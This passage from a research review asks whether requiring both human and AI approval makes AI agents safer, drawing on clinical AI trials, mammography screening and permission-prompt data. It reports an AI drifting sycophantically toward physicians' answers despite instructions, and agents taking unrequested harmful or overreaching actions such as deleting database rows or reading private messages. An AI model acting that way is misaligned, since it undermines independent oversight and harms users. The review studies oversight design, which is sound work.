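The radiologists gained more when GPT-4's main answer was right more often, so better advice could explain much of the difference, even if nobody used the reasoning to catch a mistake. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching different explanations to the same AI answers.

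A plain report of a command's effects, like the one Caper produces, is probably safer in an approval prompt than an argument for approving the command, because the argument is likely to repeat any mistake the AI made.

### Committing to an answer first

If seeing the AI's verdict is the problem, the person could write down an answer first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to do this with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two possible answers and stated how confident they were, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The model's answer was right for three out of four of the questions each person saw.

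Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%.

The participants had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right, but also by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Writing down a judgement first did not keep people from abandoning it, though most of them knew little about the subjects and so had good reason to change their minds.

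Recchia and colleagues also tested whether seeing both sides would help. Half the participants read the model's best argument for each answer before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Across all questions, they got 73% correct against the others' 69%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate. A case for refusing could still be worth showing beside an approval prompt, since seeing both sides helped when the model was wrong.

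In a second experiment, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in what the model had told them, even when it was wrong. Someone who already has an answer in mind may search for confirmation, so an approver who starts from the AI's verdict may not reach an independent one, even after investigating.

### Which of them goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They had 70 American physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. Physicians in the human-first order answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both orders, the AI could also compare the physician's analysis with its own and criticize each.

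| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | not compared |
| Human first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then human | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first order scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be chance.

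AI-first order probably did well because the AI was good. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in its advice, so we can't tell from their scores which order makes people better at catching its mistakes. AI-first order looks at least as good for a developer who wants the best single answer from a person advised by a strong AI, but a developer who wants a second check needs to know what happens when the AI is wrong.

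Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own view, using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. The researchers also measured dependence on the AI, as the share of people who were right only when it was right. Seeing the AI first raised that share by about 8 points among lay people, which may be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who received fluent written arguments, even though physicians otherwise resisted wrong advice well.

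Seeing the AI's verdict first can make people more accurate on the many cases it gets right and less accurate on the few it gets wrong, leaving their average accuracy unchanged. That average is therefore a poor measure for someone whose only job is to catch what the AI missed, since only the cases the AI got wrong count.

### When the AI follows the human

If the human answers first, the AI may follow the human instead. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it hadn't.

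They took 58 sessions, half from each order, and compared the AI's supposedly independent analysis with the answers that physicians had given before consulting it:

| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI listed all the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

So the AI's answers shifted towards the physician's view. If the AI also had to approve the decision, it could become the rubber stamp. In the same arm, 97% of physicians said seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

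The evidence is limited. The 58 sessions covered only two cases, and the researchers did this analysis only after noticing the pattern. The AI listed five diagnoses and the physician only three, so the AI could add the physician's ideas without changing its own first choice. The comparison also doesn't show how often the AI endorsed a physician's mistake, because listing a diagnosis isn't the same as approving it.

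Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate agreement higher than criticism. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion evidently wasn't enough to prevent sycophancy.

The remedy is easier to apply to an AI than to a person. Software can send the case to the model without the physician's answers and reveal them only after the model has recorded a verdict. Likewise, if a user has already approved an agent's proposed payment, the automated check doesn't need that information.

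The check needs the user's original request to assess whether the payment serves it. But where a clear instruction from the user lifts most blocks, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the check usually can't stop a clear but careless order.

### What separation costs

The surest way to keep the verdicts separate is to hide each from the other party until both are recorded. Human-first order keeps the AI from influencing the person's first answer. But in all the human-first experiments above, people could revise that answer after seeing the AI's verdict, and the AI influenced their final answers.

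When both the human and the AI must approve an action, the worrying change of mind is a person withdrawing a refusal after learning that the AI approved. A developer therefore has to decide whether the person's refusal is final.

Making the person's first verdict final preserves the cases in which only the person caught the problem, but it also preserves the person's mistakes, which may be common. In the human-first arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in only 12, as one would expect with a good AI. If an action can wait, the developer could keep it blocked and send the dispute to another person who has seen neither verdict.

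Separation also takes time. Cases took about ten and a half minutes in AI-first order and 57 seconds longer in human-first order, a difference that could be chance. Without six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was unlikely to be chance. The relative increase would probably be larger for an approver who has to form a judgement before seeing the AI's, instead of glancing at a summary marked as safe.

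The person would also have to review every action, not only those the AI had approved. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, they would read about 12% more, but one in 100 of the actions they read would be bad, instead of about one in 890.

A company could manage this for a handful of large transfers each day. For a programming agent that runs hundreds of commands, it would bring back the prompts that auto mode removed, and each one would take longer to answer.

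## Does a clinician with AI beat the better of the two?

Advice from an AI usually makes people more accurate than they are alone. Complementarity, where the pair also beats the AI alone, is harder to achieve. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the pairs scored on average about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) above people alone, but about 0.23 below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

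That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

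People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check adds the least where the AI is strongest.

In more than 95% of these systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply to AI advice rather than AI vetoes. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), as an approver does. They did better than either alone at creating content such as text or images (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

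### Newer evidence

Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss disappears when only the studies from 2022–23 count, so it might have been a feature of older AI. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same loss in a much larger collection of experiments, all with generative AI. AI agents found the experiments and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two.

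The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the 2024 analysis included almost none of these studies, so the agreement between the two analyses is good evidence that the pattern is real.

Human-AI pairs did better when each handled a different part of the task. This is weak evidence for giving them separate jobs, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

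Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such results are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is wrong. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the papers had a condition that told people the right answer after each case. With that feedback, human–AI pairs scored 0.12 above the better of the human or the AI alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When people got no feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with a clear loss (−0.31).

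People who approve an agent's actions mostly work without feedback. They rarely find out whether an action they refused would have done harm, and they may not learn that one they approved was harmful until weeks later, if ever. Telling them which planted bad actions they missed would give them some feedback.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies. Most reported benefits, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. A team that performs better than its doctor alone but worse than its AI alone can count as a success or a failure, depending on which of the two it is compared with.

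### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues explain where a pair's gains come from. For each case, they record whether the clinician's unaided answer was right, whether the AI's was, and whether the clinician's final answer was. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, that gives eight patterns. In pattern 101, for example, the clinician was right, the AI was wrong and the clinician kept the right answer. Here are the counts for two of their seven datasets, radiologists reading knee MRI scans and endoscopists classifying colorectal lesions:

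| Pattern | Clinician alone | AI | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
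| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

"Human correction" means that when clinicians disagree with the AI and keep their own answer, they are right more often than wrong, so 101 must be larger than 010 in the table. "Algorithmic correction" means that when clinicians switch to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong, so 011 must be larger than 100.

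Campagner and colleagues prove that if clinicians never abandon an answer they share with the AI, the pair is more accurate than either member alone exactly when two conditions hold: the clinician corrects the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it, and the AI corrects the clinician more often than it misleads them. The final answers differ from the AI's only where the clinician overrules it, so the pair gains a correct answer over the AI each time the clinician is right to overrule and loses one each time the clinician is wrong to. The comparison with the clinician alone works the same way, using the cases where the clinician switches to the AI's answer.

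Clinicians sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, so the general theorem includes those cases. A pair shows complementarity, meaning it beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone, exactly when its net gain from settling disagreements is larger than its net loss from abandoning shared answers in both comparisons. The three digits in each code show whether the clinician, the AI and the pair, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). The net gain over the AI is the number of 101 cases minus the number of 010 cases, and the net gain over the clinician is 011 minus 100. The net loss is 110 minus 001 in both comparisons. The theorem follows from counting cases, so it is true of any pair. It helps locate a pair's problem but doesn't provide a way to fix it.

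The radiologists were right to overrule the AI 202 times and wrong to do so 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, so they finished with 46 fewer correct answers than the AI alone. The endoscopists gained 703 correct answers by overruling their AI and another 72 by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. They therefore gave 775 more correct answers than the AI alone, and 359 more than they had given unaided.

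### The dominance trap

Only three of the seven datasets showed complementarity: the colorectal lesions, a set of spinal X-rays, and one of three other endoscopy studies. In all three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the clinicians' corrections did not improve on it. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that people come to rely on a strong AI and stop correcting it, so the pair does worse than the AI alone.

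Their counts support the pattern but not that explanation. Clinicians fell short of the AI mainly because they ignored its correct advice. When the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 238 times out of 284, or 84%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer 21 times out of 223, or 9%. In the other three datasets where clinicians with AI did not beat the better of the two, clinicians kept their wrong answer 59% to 66% of the time and switched to the AI's wrong answer about 15% of the time.

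The endoscopists, who did show complementarity, accepted the AI's wrong answer far more often, in 540 of 1,494 cases (36%). But they kept their own error in only 251 of the 1,078 cases where the AI was right (23%), which more than offset the errors they accepted from it.

Human correction is also harder when the AI is better than the clinician, because there are more cases where only the AI is right than cases where only the clinician is. Radiologists who had ignored the AI completely would have failed the test too, since only they were right in 223 cases and only the AI was right in 284.

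The radiologists' stubbornness is less of a fault under a rule that requires both the human and the AI to agree. They made poor use of the AI's advice, but when they were right and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 91% of the time. A second approval is worth having only if people do that.

Seven datasets are too few to say much about causes. The AI was also simulated in all four datasets without complementarity, while the two studies with a real AI both showed it. Perhaps clinicians had less reason to follow a simulated AI's advice.

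### Shared errors, and what the rule would have scored

The endoscopists and their AI were both wrong in 13.0% of cases, compared with 6.3% if their errors had been independent. The radiologists and their AI were both wrong in 5.4% of cases, compared with 4.7% if independent. Always siding with whichever was right would have given an accuracy of 87.0% on the colorectal lesions and 94.6% on the knee scans. The radiologists therefore had more to gain from their AI than the endoscopists did, but they gained less. Shared errors limit how accurate a pair can be, and how people handle disagreements determines how close they get to that limit.

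We can't work out from these counts how a rule requiring both to agree would have done, because they show only whether each answer was correct, not what the answer was. Suppose a clinic treats a lesion only if the endoscopist and the AI both call it dangerous. If they disagree, the clinic doesn't treat, which is correct if the lesion is harmless and a mistake if it is dangerous. The table shows both cases as one right answer and one wrong one.

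The endoscopists and the AI disagreed 2,572 times. The rule would have been right in anywhere from 62.7% of cases, if all the disputed lesions were dangerous, to 87.0%, if all were harmless. To match the 80.2% that the endoscopists achieved with advice, about 72% of the disputed lesions would have to be harmless. The original records list each diagnosis, so they could show the true share.

### Breast screening

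Breast screening is the largest field test of human and AI readers. In the British, German and Swedish programmes, two people normally read each mammogram. In most centres, if either of them flags it, a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, though some British centres convene a panel only when the two disagree. Both readers must therefore agree before a woman is sent home without further discussion, but a single flag doesn't guarantee a recall, because the panel can dismiss it.

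Researchers have added AI to this process in several ways:

- **MASAI** randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made every decision.
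- **PRAIM** followed 461,818 women in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe an AI that tagged some examinations as normal and showed an alert if a radiologist passed one that it rated highly suspicious. Either of the two radiologists could still send a case to the panel.
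- **ScreenTrustCAD**, another Swedish study, used AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists couldn't see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high enough AI score sent a case to the panel even if neither radiologist had flagged it.
- **The London study**, by Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the old mammograms of 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's verdict with that of Google's AI. Pairs of readers then acted as the panel.
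- **GEMINI** ran in Aberdeen with 10,889 women. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had people look again at every mammogram that only the AI had flagged. They also calculated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman could go home.

The next table compares each arrangement with two human readers. MASAI's cancer figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Its recall figures come from Sánchez and cover only the first 80,033 women. The ScreenTrustCAD row is for one radiologist plus the AI, and the GEMINI row is for both uses of the AI together.

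| Study | Cancers found, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 | 2.2% and 2.0% |
| PRAIM | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4% more with AI | 4% fewer with AI |
| London | 7.8 and 7.6 per 1,000 | 3.9% and 4.2% |
| GEMINI | 10.7 and 9.7 per 1,000 | 0.8% fewer with AI |

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. In PRAIM, more than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts. The rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. PRAIM also wasn't randomised, since radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI.

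A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after the readers have found nothing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final count of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a rise of 20% or more with AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

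MASAI's radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The trial is therefore good evidence for sorting cases by risk and giving radiologists advice. It doesn't show that a second human approval helps, because the AI-supported programme removed that approval for most women.

### What the human reader adds to the AI

Most of these studies compare an AI-supported programme with two humans, so they can't show whether a clinician with AI beats the AI alone. ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing this. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI with one radiologist found 104%. Adding the radiologist therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 6%, although the two figures' margins of error overlap.

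In PRAIM, recalls prompted by the AI's alerts found cancer much more often than recalls prompted by radiologists overriding the AI. In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them to the panel anyway. The panel recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer, or about one in 95. Radiologists also saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had judged normal and accepted 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers, more than one for every three women recalled.

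Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening and recalled 15% fewer women. It is hard to say whether the 20 cancers found by reading those examinations justify about 1,900 unnecessary recalls and 310,000 readings (two for each examination). But a programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using their time elsewhere.

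The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. In the control group, where they saw no tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 when the tag was available. But the counts are small, and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI on easier examinations. In both groups, they sent about 5% of the normal-rated examinations to the panel, which suggests that they were still willing to disagree with the tag.

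### When the panel overrules the AI

In the London study, the AI's advantage nearly vanished once a panel had reviewed the disagreements. Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months, so they could count cancers that nobody had found at the time. They recorded how many of these the readers flagged and how many the panel then recalled:

| | Two humans | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by either reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
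| Cancers recalled after the panel | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women flagged by either reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women recalled after the panel | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The human and the AI together flagged almost a third of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared between screenings. After the panel's review, fewer than one in ten were still flagged. In all, panels overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged.

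The panels often had good reason to dismiss the AI's flag. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and for 36 of them the AI had pointed to the wrong place, so a panel could look there and find nothing. For another 24, though, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Some of these cancers may have been too faint for a person to recognise even when marked.

Without the panels, the programme would have recalled far too many women. In the arm with AI, the panels spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and dismissed about 117 cancers, which is roughly 33 women spared for each cancer dismissed. Many of those cancers would have become apparent only years later, so it isn't obvious that the panels set their standard for recall too high.

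Replacing a reader with an AI also created more disagreements to settle. Cases going to the panel rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Most of the increase came from the centre that convened a panel only when the readers disagreed, where the number more than doubled. Warren and colleagues still estimate readers would save about 40% of their time overall, assuming a panel review takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

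A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that using the AI as second reader raised detection from about 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The study measured detection before any panel had met, and the London result suggests that a panel would remove much of the gain. Google made the AI, and its article *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) calls for research on how readers handle predictions they disagree with.

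GEMINI's reviewers also dismissed most of what the AI flagged. Of the 1,345 women whom only the AI flagged for recall, the reviewers recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. A panel had already considered four of those 11 during routine screening without recalling them, and the AI's flag prompted the second review that led to their recall. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women they didn't recall have cancer, because the three-year follow-up isn't finished.

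GEMINI also produced the most favourable result for a both-must-agree rule. If the programme had sent a woman home whenever one human reader and the AI both cleared her, with a second human reading the remaining cases, it would have found every cancer that routine screening found. It would also have recalled 12% fewer women and cut the workload by 37%. This calculation uses recorded verdicts, so it assumes that the first reader would be just as careful knowing that the only other reader was an AI.

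A panel can make the opposite mistake and drop a human's correct objection because the AI didn't flag anything. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Both times they worked as two readers and a panel. With AI, they caught 75% of cancers, down from 81%, but cleared 86% of healthy women, up from 67%. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without AI and caught 16 they had missed. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, and its high share here had probably made the radiologists too ready to flag mammograms even without AI.

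For AI agents, whoever can override the automated check plays the panel's role. If a user can overrule the AI's veto after a quick look, most of the extra harmful actions the AI catches may still go ahead, just as the London panels missed most of the extra cancers. A check that identifies exactly what is wrong, such as an account number that doesn't match the invoice, gives the user something to verify before dismissing the warning.

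## Do people keep checking when prompts are frequent and errors rare?

Radiologists who read screening mammograms also look for something rare, but that is their job. Someone approving an AI agent's actions is usually trying to get other work done, and may answer dozens of prompts a day that are nearly all harmless. The effectiveness of requiring both human and AI approval depends more on whether that person keeps reading the prompts than on how well a volunteer does on a single case.

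### What usage data can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone can't show that users have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. A reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9% of prompts, close to the 100% approved by someone who never read them. Users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so on this assumption most refusals are of harmless commands, perhaps because the user wants the job done differently.

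That may also be why users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Most users have an opinion about how to do the job, but few have an opinion about a line of shell code. So this rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns against treating repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A developer who relaxes the checks because a user always says yes could be wrong to assume consent, since the user may just be tired.

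Clearer evidence comes from how people avoid prompts, since a second approval protects users only while they leave it on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions. People choose what to report, so this doesn't show how often such harm happens.

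Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

These users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who chose auto mode and for what work. The flagging could also distort the gap. If the safety systems tend to flag sessions in which auto mode blocked something, the auto mode group will contain extra sessions without harm, which will lower its percentage of harmful sessions without making anyone safer.

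Users' own rules also complicate the comparison. In manual mode, these rules let some commands run without a prompt, while auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may come from commands that no person saw. Auto mode, however, lets agents work for longer, which gives them more chances to do harm in each session. Anthropic could settle this by randomly assigning new users a default mode and following all their sessions.

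### An experiment with 18 requests

Yan ran a controlled comparison in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions in one day, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport and wrapping up a trip. The user's instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

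One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that a model had escalated after judging every action in advance. Before the day began, a third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%. They mostly chose "ask", then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, but the gap was at least as large among the people assigned at random. All three groups felt equally in control.

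The experiment had no group in which the model could veto an action, but the model's verdicts were the same for everyone, so we can work out what a veto would have done. The model escalated all seven overreach actions and also three actions that the task required: moving a promotional email to the trash, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the ride to the airport.

| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed |
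|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| The model escalates, and the person can allow the action | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| The model's objection is final (calculated) | 100% | 72.7% |

The last two rows use the same objections from the same model. Letting people overrule them let through most of the required work that a veto would have stopped, but also 46% of the overreach. People approved about 89% of the escalated actions that the task required, so they could tell required actions from overreach to some extent, but they weren't strict enough to stop most of what the model had doubts about.

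If both the human and the model had to approve each action, the human's approval would have added nothing here, because the model's veto would have left only eight actions to decide. All eight were required, so any refusal would have been a mistake. People who decided every action refused 5.9% of the required ones. At that rate, the pair would have completed between 67% and 73% of the required work.

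That result depends on the model having caught seven out of seven such actions, but a model that misses as many as a third of them could still catch all seven by luck. The model was also choosing whether to ask a person, not whether to block the action. It might have objected less if told that its objection would be final. Users would also soon find a way around a veto that leaves the traveller without a ride to the airport.

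Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. In the group that decided everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which hardly anyone would mind. But people in the third group had said beforehand which kinds of action the assistant should never take on its own initiative, and they still approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions of those kinds that they saw.

Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Even when they decided every action, they approved 40% of the overreaching ones, so people let a lot through even when fatigue and rarity have little chance to affect them.

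### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people doing a visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the classic experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

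One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and need more convincing that they have found something. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another. The researchers had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when targets were rare, which surprised the researchers.

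If that is right, making people look for longer won't help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempted remedies and reports that forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. There is therefore little evidence that locking an "Approve" button for five seconds would help.

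The effect did disappear when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there. But it returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. An approver could likewise pick the most suspicious of ten actions, but would still have to decide whether to refuse it.

When both a human and an AI must approve an action and the AI reviews it first, the human sees bad actions less often. In the earlier example, about one in 890 of the actions that reach the human is bad, instead of one in 100. A better AI makes bad actions even rarer for the human, who may then be more likely to miss them.

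The effect may differ in size between approving commands and searching pictures. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching requests when these made up seven of 18 requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands when each session contained only one. This difference fits the prevalence effect, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and how easy the requests were to understand.

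### When two people check

People may check less when they know another person is checking the same thing. In the psychologist Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people did several tasks at once, one of which was to check an automated system's decisions. Those who shared the checking with a partner did so much less of it than those who worked alone that the two partners together didn't check significantly more decisions than one person. The drop was smaller when people expected feedback on their own checking.

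*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested people who check one after the other. They looked for the letter E in blurry simulated mammograms, and only one image in ten contained it. In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's results. The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people working independently at that 40% rate would have found about 64% between them, so knowing about a partner did not lower the share of targets found.

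In the second experiment, the second person saw marks that seemed to come from the first. Cymek had scripted these marks. They were all correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked:

| | Time per image | Share of the last nine targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 seconds | 36% |
| First checker | 8.9 seconds | 44% |
| Second checker, who saw marks | 7.0 seconds | 34% |

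The second checkers spent less time than the first, but the differences in how many targets they found could be due to chance. Combined, the first and second checkers still found 67% of the targets. The second checkers also raised far fewer false alarms, 0.42 per person compared with 3.84 for the first. An approver who sees the AI's verdict first might therefore refuse fewer good actions.

Having other work to do matters, though. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people had other tasks as well, and second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked far less than people working alone. When they couldn't see the ratings, they checked as much as people working alone. Most people who use agents have other tasks too. The effect may also occur when the partner is a machine. Gizmodo reported on a study in which inspectors found fewer defects in circuit boards after hearing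 that a competent robot had already checked them.

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check a medicine and agree on it before a patient gets it. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's result, and primed if the second nurse already knows that result. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

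Primed checks didn't reduce errors or their severity compared with a check by one nurse. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. When the hospital didn't require a second check but nurses did one anyway, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps people check better when they choose to, but the nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful and so make fewer mistakes.

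Nurses had understandable reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes primed checks as "performative at best", but they let nurses meet the two-signature requirement when short of staff and time. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A programmer could reason the same way when asked to approve a command that has already run safely fifty times.

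Evidence that independent checks work is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence that two nurses prevent more errors than one. Only three of its studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which accepts that good studies are scarce but recommends using the checks judiciously. Buterin takes a similar position on agents, that only risky actions should need both approvals.

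### Fewer prompts, or plans instead of steps

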